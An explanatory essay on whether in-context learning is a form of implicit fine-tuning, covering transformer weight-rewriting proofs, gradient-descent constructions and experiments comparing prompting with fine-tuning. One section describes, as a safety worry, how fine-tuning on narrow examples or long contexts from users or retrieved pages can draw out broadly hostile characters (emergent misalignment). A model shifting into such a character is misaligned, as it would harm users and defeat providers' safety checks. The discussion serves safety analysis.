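# In-Context Learning as Implicit Fine-Tuning in Closed Chat Products

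## In-context learning, fine-tuning and what a closed chat product leaves open

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour caused by examples or other text in its input, without any change to the model itself. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small dataset, which does change the model. The two can have similar effects, and some theoretical work describes in-context learning as an implicit form of fine-tuning. Most people use language models through chat products such as ChatGPT or Claude, where they can send any text but cannot retrain the model. If text alone can do much of what retraining does, preventing users from retraining the model protects less than it seems to.

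### Weights, tokens and the context window

A language model, as Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, defines it, is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, where a token is a word, a fragment of a word or a single character. Such a model usually writes one token at a time. For a sequence of three tokens the calculation is

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

and longer sequences continue the pattern. Each factor answers the same question: given the tokens so far, how likely is each possible next one? The software picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again.

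A language model calculates its next token from its weights and its context. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. The context is all the text the model processes before it produces the next token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current chat models, an attention layer gathers information from earlier tokens and gives more weight to those relevant to the current one. A feed-forward layer then multiplies the result by a fixed table of weights. Changing the context therefore changes the numbers these layers process without changing the weights.

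The context window is the most text that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares it to "working memory" in *Context windows*, a page of its developer documentation, and distinguishes it from the large body of text used in training. Most current Claude models have a window of one million tokens, and some older ones have 200,000. The system prompt, every message, every document and the model's own output all count towards the limit. A model has no other record of a conversation, so the software resends the earlier exchange with each new message. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect known as context rot.

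### One rule taught in two ways

Suppose someone wants a model to label sentences K if they mention an animal and M if they do not. The letters are arbitrary, so the model cannot know the rule beforehand. The user can teach it by putting four labelled sentences in the prompt: "The heron stood in the reeds" with K, "The train was late" with M, "Two dogs slept on the porch" with K, and "She repainted the kitchen" with M. If the prompt then ends with an unlabelled fifth sentence, "A goat ate the hedge", a capable model will very probably answer K. The four worked examples are called "shots", and they do not change the model's weights. In a new conversation without them, the model no longer has the rule.

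Fine-tuning would use the same pairs differently. The training program shows the model one sentence and reads off the probability that the model gives to the right letter. It takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the error, or loss L. Then it works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers it:

W_new = W_old − η · ∇L

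Here ∇L is the gradient, the list of those responses, and η sets the size of the step. After enough passes, the model should answer K to the goat sentence without any examples before it, in every conversation, for everyone who uses that copy. Four examples would be very few for training. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500.

Engineers already treat in-context learning and fine-tuning as partial substitutes. Google Cloud lists shortening prompts by removing worked examples as a reason to fine-tune, and also suggests tuning for chatbots that must keep to a persona. In-context learning can sometimes replace fine-tuning too. Ott recounts that GPT-3, the OpenAI model that first drew wide attention to in-context learning, sometimes matched models fine-tuned on thousands of examples. He also cites a finding that the format of the examples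 in a prompt often matters more than whether their labels are correct. This fits the parallel less well, because training on wrong labels would be expected to teach the wrong labels.

### How text gets into a closed chat product

A closed chat product is a service in which users send text to a model but can neither see nor change its weights. The chat box is only one of the ways text can reach the model.

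| Channel | What it holds | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede the conversation | The provider, and the developer of any app built on the provider's model |
| Past turns | Earlier messages and replies | The user writes the messages, the model generates the replies, and the provider's software decides how much to send back |
| Retrieved documents | Uploaded files, search results, passages from a company library | The documents' authors; the user or the search software chooses among them |
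| Tool output | Results from running code, opening a web page or calling another service | Whoever runs the program or page, often a stranger to the user |
| Saved memory | Notes carried over from earlier conversations | The provider's software, which draws on what the user has written |
| Compaction summaries | A short version of the older part of a long session | The model writes them when the provider's or developer's software calls for one |

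Users see only part of the model's context. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, notes that users may be unaware of the system and developer messages. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also starts each session with a system prompt. *Explore the context window*, Anthropic's interactive simulation of such a session, lists the prompt at 4,200 tokens with the note "You never see it."

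Software also edits the older text. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows the context window, OpenAI shortens it, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain. Anthropic offers developers automatic summaries of earlier turns and notes that chat interfaces such as its own can drop the oldest text first. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, its servers can also clear old tool results before a prompt reaches the model.

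Past turns in a conversation could serve as examples of how the model behaves. In a chat product, the application labels each message with its source, so a user cannot pass off invented text as the model's earlier reply. A user can still paste an invented dialogue into a message, but it counts as the user's text. OpenAI lets developers who use the same model through its API send any sequence of messages, including "assistant" messages that the model never produced.

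Providers try to limit the influence of each channel. OpenAI ranks instructions by source in what it calls the chain of command, with its own fixed rules first, followed by system messages, developers, users and finally a tier of defaults. Tool output, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority. The ranking is still central in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026).

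But the ranking applies to instructions, and four labelled sentences contain none. OpenAI also deliberately lets contextual cues or a user's history override the lowest tier without an explicit request. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing. For the higher tiers, OpenAI directs the model not to let lower-level content, including its own previous messages, affect how it interprets higher-level principles. OpenAI concedes in the same document that its production models do not yet fully reflect this intent.

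### Open weights and hosted fine-tuning

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can train the model further without the developer's knowledge. Hosted fine-tuning gives customers less access. On Google's service, a customer uploads a file of examples and chooses a base model and a few settings, such as the number of passes over the data. Google Cloud runs the training and gives the customer an address for querying the tuned model. The customer has changed how the model behaves, but the weights never leave Google. Users of a closed chat product cannot fine-tune the model at all.

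Most large firms do more than one of these things. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight firms in *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025). Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had released the weights of their frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba had not, though all but Anthropic had released the weights of at least one lesser model. Three of those five also sold hosted fine-tuning. Anthropic offered it only for Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model, through Amazon. OpenAI offered it for the GPT-4.1 family and a small reasoning model, and Google offered it for models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which represented its frontier in the comparison.

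OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning on its self-serve platform. On 7 May 2026 it told developers that organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer start one. From 2 July it also shut out those that had not used a tuned model in the preceding 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will no longer be able to create jobs. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. So for a growing share of commercial use, context will be the only way an outsider can change what a model does.

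### The worry about the default assistant

Before release, a developer trains a chat model to behave as one helpful, even-tempered character, the default assistant, and testers question that character in fresh conversations. Some hold that checking the default assistant's goals is not enough. A model trained on the writing of many people can produce many other characters, and the developer's training makes one of them the usual one without necessarily removing the rest. A little fine-tuning can bring out the others, sometimes by accident. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrow bad examples leads to broadly hostile answers, and in weird generalisation, examples that look harmless one by one shift the whole character. On this view, a safety check has to cover every character the model can easily be made to adopt.

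The worry may not apply to a closed product. If nobody outside the company can fine-tune the model, nobody outside can take the step that the argument depends on, and users will get the default assistant character.

The reply is sound for fine-tuning, but whether it is enough depends on which characters context can bring out. A model's reachable characters are those that a stated kind and amount of intervention can draw from it. If a long conversation or a pile of documents reaches only mild variations on the default assistant, closing the weights prevents most large changes of character. If it reaches much the same characters as a small training run, every user already has a weak form of the fine-tuning access that the provider withheld, and so does the author of any web page that the product retrieves. Context might also reach some of those characters, but only with far more examples or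 only for a short while.

Even if in-context learning and fine-tuning overlapped completely, they would still differ in how long their effects last and whom they reach. A fine-tuned model keeps its new behavior for everyone who uses it, while the effect of a context ends when the text leaves the window. Saved memory weakens that contrast because it can bring old text into a new conversation.

### Three claims behind one phrase

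People who call in-context learning a kind of fine-tuning may mean any of three things, and each has a different kind of evidence.

The weakest claim concerns outputs. For a given context there is some change of weights that would make the model give the same output without the context as it now gives with it. In the labelling example, someone could delete the four sentences, alter certain weights and still get K for the goat. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove a result of this type for transformer blocks. If T is the model's output, W its weights, C the context and x the current token, then

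T_W(C, x) = T_{W+ΔW}(x)

for a change ΔW that they can write down exactly. Nobody carries this change out. It is an implicit update, which analysts calculate afterwards, and it differs from token to token, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that serves for every input. Other proofs buy a fuller equivalence with stronger assumptions. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, treat a context as something that selects adapted parameters, and show that adapting parameters explicitly and adapting through context come to the same calculation when the features are fixed, the final prediction step is linear and the error is squared. Results like these establish that a matching weight change exists. They do not establish that any ordinary training run would have arrived at it, still less what sort of character would come with it.

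A stronger claim is that as the model processes the examples, its layers carry out something like the gradient steps of training. Much of the support comes from small transformers trained on linear regression, where researchers know the right answer and can compare the model's internal steps with real gradient descent. In that setting, Dherin and colleagues found that the implicit updates and actual fine-tuning reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. It is much less certain that this carries over to large chat models. Ott presents a rival Bayesian explanation alongside the gradient-descent one, in which the model infers from the examples which of many familiar tasks it faces. On that explanation, the four sentences would identify a rule that the model could already apply. The distinction may matter less for characters, since the model ends up playing a hostile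 character even if the context only selects one it could already play.

The claim most relevant to closed products is that a model shows the same behaviours after a similar number of examples, whether it gets them in context or in training. This could be true even if the internal procedures had nothing in common. No proof can settle it, so testing it takes experiments that give a model the same data both ways, count the examples and measure what the model then does on unrelated questions.

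A long context window has room for many examples. If each worked example is 100 tokens long, the 500 examples at the upper end of Google's advice take up 50,000 tokens, a twentieth of a one-million-token window. The harder issue is how much the model learns from each example. A training run may go over its dataset several times and stores the result in the weights, while a model reads a long context only once, and its recall gets worse as the context gets longer.

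## Proofs that a context can be rewritten as a change of weights

Of the three claims, only the one about outputs has a full proof for ordinary transformers. Dherin and colleagues prove it with a short calculation that depends on how a transformer passes information from one token to another.

### Attention and the layer after it

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It processes these vectors in a stack of blocks, each consisting mainly of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer.

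Tokens exchange information only in the attention layer. The layer calculates three vectors from each token, called the query, the key and the value. To update the latest token, it multiplies that token's query with the key of each token so far, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. The layer then sums the values, each weighted by its share. For instance, at the end of the animal-labelling prompt, where the model has to write a letter, the layer might give large shares to the sentences about the heron and the dogs and to the K after each of them.

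The feed-forward layer works on one token at a time, so the context can affect its result only through the attention output. The layer multiplies that output by a matrix of weights, W, and then applies a nonlinear function and a second matrix. Let a be the attention output when the token stands alone, and a + d the output when the context comes before it. The vector d is then everything the context contributes to this token in this block.

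### The smallest equivalent change

With the context, the feed-forward layer begins by computing W(a + d). Without it, the layer computes Wa. Dherin and colleagues look for a patch, a matrix M that closes the gap when they add it to W:

(W + M)a = W(a + d), which simplifies to Ma = Wd

Many matrices satisfy this equation. They choose the one whose squared entries have the smallest sum, and prove that there is exactly one such matrix:

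M = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and |a|² is the sum of the squares of its entries. A column times a row gives a rank-1 matrix, meaning one whose rows are all multiples of a single row. The formula holds unless a is zero, because aᵀ times a is |a|², which cancels the denominator and leaves Wd. Everything after W can stay unchanged because it receives the same numbers as before.

An example with two-number vectors shows how this works. Let W have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), so that it keeps a vector's first number and doubles the second. Let a = (1, 1) and d = (1, −1).

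- With the context, the attention output is a + d = (2, 0), and W turns it into (2, 0).
- Without the context, W turns (1, 1) into (1, 2).
- The patch has to supply Wd = (1, −2). The formula gives a matrix M with the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, −1).
- The patched matrix W + M has the rows (1.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1). It turns (1, 1) into (2, 0), which is the output with the context.

Other rank-1 patches would work too. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (−2, 0) also turns (1, 1) into (1, −2). But on a token whose attention output is (1, −1), this patch adds (1, −2), while the smallest patch adds nothing. Two patches can therefore give the same result on one token and different results on the next, so which one counts as "the" implicit update is a convention. The smallest patch is a natural choice because it does not change W's effect on any vector at right angles to a.

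Real transformers need one more correction because they have skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Part of the attention output therefore never passes through W. Dherin and colleagues compensate by adding d to the bias, a fixed vector that the feed-forward layer adds at its end. They then patch the blocks from bottom to top, so that each block receives the input it would have had with the context. In a ten-layer transformer they trained on linear regression, the outputs with the context and with the patches differed by about 10⁻⁶ at each layer. This is a check on the algebra and on rounding error, since the theorem already guarantees that the outputs agree.

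### Why one fixed matrix is not enough

In the worked example, the smallest patch has no effect on a token whose attention output is (1, −1), because 0.5 − 0.5 and −1 + 1 are both zero. If the context shifts that token's output by (0, 1) as well, the correct result is W(1, 0) = (1, 0), but the patched matrix gives (1, −2), the same result as without the context.

A different fixed matrix works for both tokens. With rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0, −2), it gives (1, −2) for the token at (1, 1) and (0, 2) for the token at (1, −1). These two tokens determine the matrix completely. A third token at (2, 0) is the sum of the other two, and a matrix sends a sum to the sum of the results, so the patch adds (1, 0) to that token's output. This is correct only if the context also shifts the third token by exactly (1, 0). Softmax attention doesn't guarantee that, because the shift depends nonlinearly on the token's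 query. With longer vectors, a matrix can match as many independent tokens as the vectors have entries, but a large model processes far more tokens than that.

Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, prove that a context can be rewritten as a change of weights at every position in a sequence, with a separate rank-1 update for each position. Their proof also covers blocks with layer normalisation, a rescaling step that practical transformers use. The result applies to one step of generation at a time, and they checked it on small transformers for linear regression.

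A saved fine-tune, by contrast, uses the same weights for every token. Dherin and colleagues suggest that, for general transformer blocks, no single fixed update can represent a context exactly. They also discuss a 2024 proof by Chen and colleagues that a context cannot be converted exactly into the attention weights of a standard transformer. Chen and colleagues achieved exact conversion by adding bias terms to models with a simplified form of attention.

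### The extension to current models

The original theorem relied on a bias vector to absorb d, but many current models have none, including Google's open-weight Gemma models and Meta's Llama. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, show that changes to other weights can replace the bias vector. In a Gemma block, each of the feed-forward layer's two input matrices gets a rank-1 patch. A change to the vector that rescales the layer's output entry by entry absorbs the part of d that bypasses the layer.

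Goldwaser and colleagues then prove a general version with two conditions. Some of the block's weights must be able to compensate for any change in the input to the feed-forward layer, and some must be able to add any desired vector to its output. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Falcon models meet both conditions, as do mixture-of-experts models, in which a router divides the work among several feed-forward networks. The conditions fail if a block ends by normalising its output to a scale that cannot be adjusted, because the output can then move only a limited distance, while the shift from the context can be arbitrarily large. They know of no model in use with this design.

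Their tests used Gemma 3 and Falcon. In one, they prompted the one-billion-parameter Gemma for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot. For every new token, they calculated fresh weights that absorbed the prompt and everything the model had written so far, then ran the patched model with no context. With 32-bit numbers, it produced the same token as the original model every time. With the less precise but commonly used 16-bit format, 87.5% of tokens matched, and a more stable version of the formula raised this to 100%. Falcon matched in both formats. After each mismatch, the researchers made the patched model continue from the original's token, so that one difference would not affect the rest of the sentence.

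The annoyed robot is a very small example of a character brought out by a prompt, and the patched model reproduces it word for word without the prompt. But no single set of weights contains the robot. Each token needs a new set, computed from all the text so far, so the context has in effect moved into the calculation of the patches. Goldwaser and colleagues also warn that if the patch for one token stays in place while the model continues writing, the attention values of the new tokens disrupt it.

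### Thought patches

A fixed patch might still be a good approximation. Dherin and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer for linear regression. They kept the context fixed, calculated the exact patches for between 1 and 100 sample queries, and found the single matrix closest to all of them, which they called a "thought patch". With few samples, the matrix fitted those queries and did worse on new ones, but the gap narrowed as the number of samples grew.

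Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, applied the idea to Gemma 3, a language model with one billion parameters. They ran the model on each of five to ten examples of a task, once with the instruction and once without, and recorded the difference in attention output at every layer. They averaged the differences to get a vector to add, and used a least-squares fit to get a matrix. They could then delete the instruction and see how much of its effect remained.

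| Task | Original model with the prompt | Patched model without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three one-digit numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate a French word into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translate a Spanish word into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up an entry in an invented 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |

The translation scores measure similarity in meaning, and the others count exact answers. The arithmetic result is a little less impressive than it looks, because Mazzawi and colleagues tested on 20 problems after each of ten steps and reported the best step. They also had the model rewrite toxic sentences politely. The patch lowered the toxicity score from 90.5% to 6.2%, about as far as the full instruction did (6.7%), but the rewrites were less similar in meaning to the reference versions.

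The dictionary figure holds only when the test questions are phrased like the questions used to create the patch. With different phrasings, accuracy fell from 91% to 42.7% on the 32-entry dictionary, and from 100% to 83.3% even with four entries. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on particular prompt structures and hope that better regularisation will reduce it.

None of these tasks involved a persona, so the results bear only indirectly on characters. But a character, as meant here, shows up across unrelated questions, and the patches did worst when the questions differed from those used to make them. A short instruction such as "sum the numbers" still works well after the conversion, but it is an open question whether a persona built up over a long conversation would. The procedure also requires access to the weights, so a user of a closed chat product could not carry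 it out.

### Linear attention can perform a step of gradient descent

A stronger result than the rewriting theorem holds for a simplified kind of attention, where the layer's calculation is exactly one step of training on the examples in the context.

Linear attention leaves out softmax, so the raw scores weight the values directly. The context's contribution to a token with query q is then the sum of the values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with q. This sum equals q multiplied by a single matrix, which is built from the keys and values and is the same for every query. A gradient step in linear regression has a very similar form, because it is built from sums of inputs multiplied by outputs.

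Take two examples of an unknown rule, (x, y) = (1, 2) and (2, 4), and a model that predicts y as w·x. The starting weight is 0 and the step size is 0.1. The training route begins with the loss, half the sum of the squared errors:

L(w) = ½(w·1 − 2)² + ½(w·2 − 4)²

At w = 0, the slope of the loss is −(1·2 + 2·4) = −10. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 0 − 0.1 × (−10) = 1.0, so the trained model predicts 1.0 × 3 = 3 for x = 3.

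The attention route keeps every weight of the network fixed. Each example supplies its x as the key and its y as the value, and the new input 3 is the query. With a scale of 0.1 built into the layer, the output is

0.1 × (3·1·2 + 3·2·4) = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3

Training and attention add up the same products of x and y, but training multiplies the total by 3, while attention multiplies each product by 3 before summing. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) contains the same derivation for inputs of any length.

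The two examples follow y = 2x, so the right answer is 6, and one step gets only halfway. A second step would move the weight to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5, and another transformer layer can perform that step. Softmax would break the match because, with the same keys and values, it would return a weighted average of 2 and 4, which stays between them however large the new x is.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved the general version by writing down weights that make a linear attention layer carry out the step. They average the loss over the examples where the calculation above sums it, so they would need a step size of 0.2 to reach the same weight. Their construction also assumes that each token already holds an input together with its answer, which is not how text arrives in a language model, although they give evidence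 that trained transformers can first merge separate tokens into this form.

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained such layers, because writing down suitable weights does not show that training would find them. Each training task was a new linear rule with ten examples. A trained one-layer model made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched the construction up to rescalings that don't change the output. *One Step of Gradient Descent* proves for this toy setting that a single linear attention layer with the lowest possible error on linear regression data performs one gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

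Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, kept softmax and the feed-forward layers. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out one gradient step on an example in its context, though they note that their proofs cover what a transformer can implement, not what it will learn. When they trained a 16-layer transformer on regression tasks without noise, its predictions matched ordinary least squares closely and a single gradient step much less well. Least squares finds the best-fitting weight directly, so in the worked example it would set w = 2 and predict 6. Other depths and noisier data gave a closer match to other procedures, and the largest models came close to the Bayesian prediction. So even on regression, where researchers can write out every candidate algorithm, the one a transformer learns depends on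 its size and its data. Language models trained on ordinary text are a much harder case, which only experiments can settle.

### How much the proofs establish

Dherin and colleagues also describe their implicit updates as a form of gradient descent, with each new context token supplying one step. They concede that this description is partly a matter of algebra, because any sequence of additions can be written the same way. Suppose a number goes from 5 to 8 and then to 1. The first move is a gradient step of size 1 on the loss −3w, whose slope is −3 everywhere, and the second is a gradient step of the same size on the loss 7w. This doesn't show that any learning took place, because each loss was constructed to fit its own move.

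They think the description has some content because each step measures how much one more token changes the attention output. They show that with linear attention and suitably chosen weights, the step becomes a true gradient of the regression error, which recovers the construction of von Oswald and colleagues. For softmax attention, they rely on their comparison with real fine-tuning. That comparison used a one-layer model and inputs of two numbers, and they tuned the learning rate of the fine-tuning run.

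The rewriting is exact for any prompt, even one with no examples of a task, and for any weights, including the random ones a network has before training. The theorem also holds for recurrent networks, an older design without attention that is much worse at learning from its context. Dherin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on regression and found that the implicit updates stabilized in the attention model as the context grew but stayed unstable in the recurrent one. The difference between a good and a poor in-context learner therefore lies in how the updates behave rather than whether they exist.

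The smallest patch need not be small either. Its size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is |Wd| / |a|. In the worked example this is about 1.6, compared with 2.2 for W, so the context changes the matrix by about 70% of its size. If a were (0.1, 0.1) with the same d, the patch would be ten times larger, and much larger than W. Goldwaser and colleagues found mostly modest patches when they spread the change over all the layers of Gemma. When they changed only the last layers, the matrix patches shrank but the changes to the scaling vector grew, and these were several orders of magnitude larger. The theorem gives no reason to expect a short context to produce a small weight change, as people often expect of a small fine-tuning dataset.

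The rewriting theorem starts from a context and finds weights that match it. Supporting the worry about reachable characters in closed chat products would take a result in the opposite direction, showing that if a small fine-tune brings out some character, some context brings out the same one. The theorem does not show this, however many architectures it covers. The linear attention construction comes closest, because there the context that matches a training step is simply the training data. But it trains only a linear rule for predicting numbers, and a result about that rule may not carry over to a model's values or manner.

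## Tests that give the same data to the context and to the weights

The regression experiments led to a bolder claim about real language models. In December 2022, von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized that transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence learn in context by gradient descent on an implicit loss, which the forward pass constructs from the context. Their evidence came from small networks. The same month, *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to models trained on ordinary text and described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning of the model itself. If that were literally true, a user who pasted examples into a chat would in effect be fine-tuning the model.

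### The comparison inside GPT models

Dai and colleagues start from the same similarity between linear attention and a gradient step that von Oswald and colleagues used. They treat the values in attention as gradients that the model computes during the forward pass, without any training. This requires dropping the softmax, and the algebra doesn't identify a loss that these gradients would reduce, so the claim rests mainly on their measurements.

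They used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six classification tasks. For in-context learning, they put up to 32 labelled examples in the prompt. For fine-tuning, they used the same examples in the same order, trained on each for a single step, and changed only the matrices that produce keys and values. These restrictions keep the fine-tuning close to what a prompt does, since the examples in a prompt act on a new token by supplying extra keys and values. The larger model scored as follows:

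| Task | No examples | Fine-tuned | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two classes (SST2) | 71.4% | 76.9% | 95.0% |
| Sentiment, five classes (SST5) | 35.9% | 39.1% | 46.5% |
| Sentiment of reviews (MR) | 60.9% | 80.0% | 91.3% |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 75.2% | 86.1% | 90.3% |
| Topic of a news story (AGNews) | 39.8% | 65.7% | 80.3% |
| Inference from a passage (CB) | 42.9% | 57.1% | 55.4% |

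In-context learning did better than fine-tuning on five of the six tasks, and on the sixth it got one fewer question right out of 56. The comparison slightly favours in-context learning, because Dai and colleagues picked the examples that worked best in the prompt and then reused them for fine-tuning.

The researchers also checked whether in-context learning and fine-tuning fixed the same questions, because two methods can reach similar accuracy in different ways. Of the questions that each model got wrong before fine-tuning and right after it, the smaller model also got 86% right with examples in the prompt instead, and the larger model got 89%. Part of this overlap arises because in-context learning was more accurate overall. On SST2, the smaller model with examples in its prompt got 92% of the fixed questions right, but it also labelled 93% of all the sentences correctly. On CB, it got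 88% of the fixed questions right with an overall accuracy of only 57%, which is better evidence of a shared pattern, though the test was very small.

Dai and colleagues measured how the examples changed the output of each attention layer and how fine-tuning changed it. They then took the cosine between the two changes, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The average was 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger, while random changes scored about zero. The examples and fine-tuning therefore changed the outputs in related but mostly different ways. Fine-tuning also brought the model's attention scores closer to those of the prompted model, raising the similarity from 0.338 to 0.442 in the smaller model and from 0.355 to 0.434 in the larger.

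### Untrained networks and the order of the layers

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated these measurements on the smaller model and found that the method inflated the similarity. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length one before subtracting. Suppose the output without examples is a vector z of length one, and that the prompt and the fine-tuning each add unrelated noise of length √3. Both noisy outputs then have length two, so after scaling each contains half of z. Subtracting z leaves minus half of z in both differences, and their cosine is 0.25. This is higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported, although the two changes have nothing in common. Without the scaling, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

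Deutch and colleagues then ran the same test on networks with random weights. These networks have not acquired in-context learning, so any similarity they show can't come from a learned form of gradient descent. Across five tasks, the average similarity for attention outputs was 0.088 in the untrained network and 0.086 in the trained model. For changes in attention scores, rather than their raw values, the average similarity was 0.22 in the trained model and 0.15 in the untrained one, and the trained model was clearly ahead on three of the five tasks. So some of the resemblance depends on training, but much less than the original figures suggested.

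They also point to a difference in how information travels. When a model processes a prompt, each layer receives information only from the layers below it, so the examples can affect the fifth layer only through the first four. Fine-tuning compares the final output with the right answer and sends the error back down, so the change to the fifth layer's weights also depends on every layer above it. A single pass up through the network cannot reproduce this dependence on higher layers.

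To see how much this matters, Deutch and colleagues built a version of fine-tuning without the backward flow. Each layer makes its own guess at the next token, and its weights change only in response to the error in that guess. This version resembled in-context learning more closely. The attention-output score rose from 0.102 to 0.167, and the score for changes in attention rose from 0.267 to 0.336, though both scores fell on AGNews. The scores are still low, and Deutch and colleagues allow that the improvement may have causes unrelated to their explanation. The regression studies mostly avoid the problem because they treat a small model of the data, such as a single weight that multiplies x, as what is being trained, rather than the transformer's own layers.

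### The order of the examples

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the debate had confused the claim that some set of transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on a given task with the claim that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. Most of the supportive studies had trained small transformers on sequences of regression examples in the same format as the test, while language models train on text that contains no such sequences.

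"Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?" compares the weights that von Oswald and colleagues constructed with those of LLaMA-7B, an early Llama model with seven billion parameters. The construction needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of entries are zero, and LLaMA's have far fewer entries near zero. This is weak evidence against a looser version of the claim, since rotating the vectors in the construction would give the same calculation with few zeros. A more serious difficulty is that the construction builds the number of examples into the weights, whereas a real model handles prompts of any length.

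Shen and colleagues' best argument against exact equivalence concerns the order of the examples. Plain gradient descent averages the error over the whole batch, so order doesn't affect the result. If in-context learning were the same algorithm, the order of the examples in the prompt wouldn't matter either. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news stories labeled by topic in ten different orders and found that the output probabilities varied considerably. They varied much less after fine-tuning, even with methods that process examples one at a time. This rules out exact equivalence, and anyone can test for order sensitivity from outside the model.

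Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on between one and eight examples and compared its ten most probable next tokens with those of the prompted model. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. But fine-tuned copies with different learning rates and stopping points also overlapped little with each other, so the low overlap may reflect the training settings as much as a fundamental difference between fine-tuning and prompting. The settings were also extreme, with 200 passes over at most eight examples, whereas Dai and colleagues made one pass. Fine-tuning did poorly with so few examples, reaching 49% accuracy on SST2 with eight and 75% with 512. A prompt with 512 examples would not fit in LLaMA's context window, but Shen and colleagues report that fine-tuning needed many more examples than prompting to reach comparable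 accuracy.

### Where the dispute stands

Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis", and the case for it has not become much stronger since. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues describe a narrower position, that in-context learning can approximate gradient descent when that is the best strategy, but how it generalises also depends on the variety of the training data and the size of the model. Theoretical work on small models has moved to other forms of gradient descent. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), for instance, proposes that transformers may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent, in which an example's influence on a new input depends on how similar the two are.

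The most recent treatment, Chlon and Huang's *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), still links in-context learning to weight changes but drops the idea of a single training run. Its appendix writes softmax attention as a weight update whose step sizes the model recalculates for every query, whereas a fine-tune is one fixed update. This fits the theorem of Dherin and colleagues, whose implicit updates also differ from token to token. Together, these results leave little of the literal claim that a large language model fine-tunes itself as it processes a prompt. The direct tests are also dated, since their models had roughly one to seven billion parameters and were far weaker than current chat models.

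For a closed product, the model's outputs matter more than the internal procedure that produces them. Several newer studies give a model the same data either in its context or through fine-tuning and test what it learns each way, without examining its internals.

### Facts and what follows from them

Lampinen and colleagues ran such a comparison on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using facts that could not have been in its training data. They tested how well it could use a fact in a form it had not been given.

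One dataset contains one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities, such as the statement that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". Models fine-tuned on sentences with the name first often fail when a question starts from the description, which researchers call the reversal curse. The training set has 3,600 examples. For one group of celebrities the name always comes first, and for the other group the model also gets separate sentences with the description first. The test gives a description from the first group and compares the probabilities the model assigns to four names, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

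With the whole dataset in its context, Gemini answered nearly every question correctly. After fine-tuning on the same data, its accuracy was close to zero, much worse than guessing. The fine-tuned model always gave the highest probability to names that had followed a description in training, regardless of the question. It had learned which names tend to come at the end of a sentence, and this pattern outweighed the facts in its answers.

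The other datasets gave the same ranking with smaller gaps.

- **Comparisons between nonsense words.** The model learned sentences such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to recognise that glon are less dangerous than femp. In-context learning did better, though by less than with the celebrities.
- **Short syllogisms.** Given that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, and in-context learning much better than fine-tuning.
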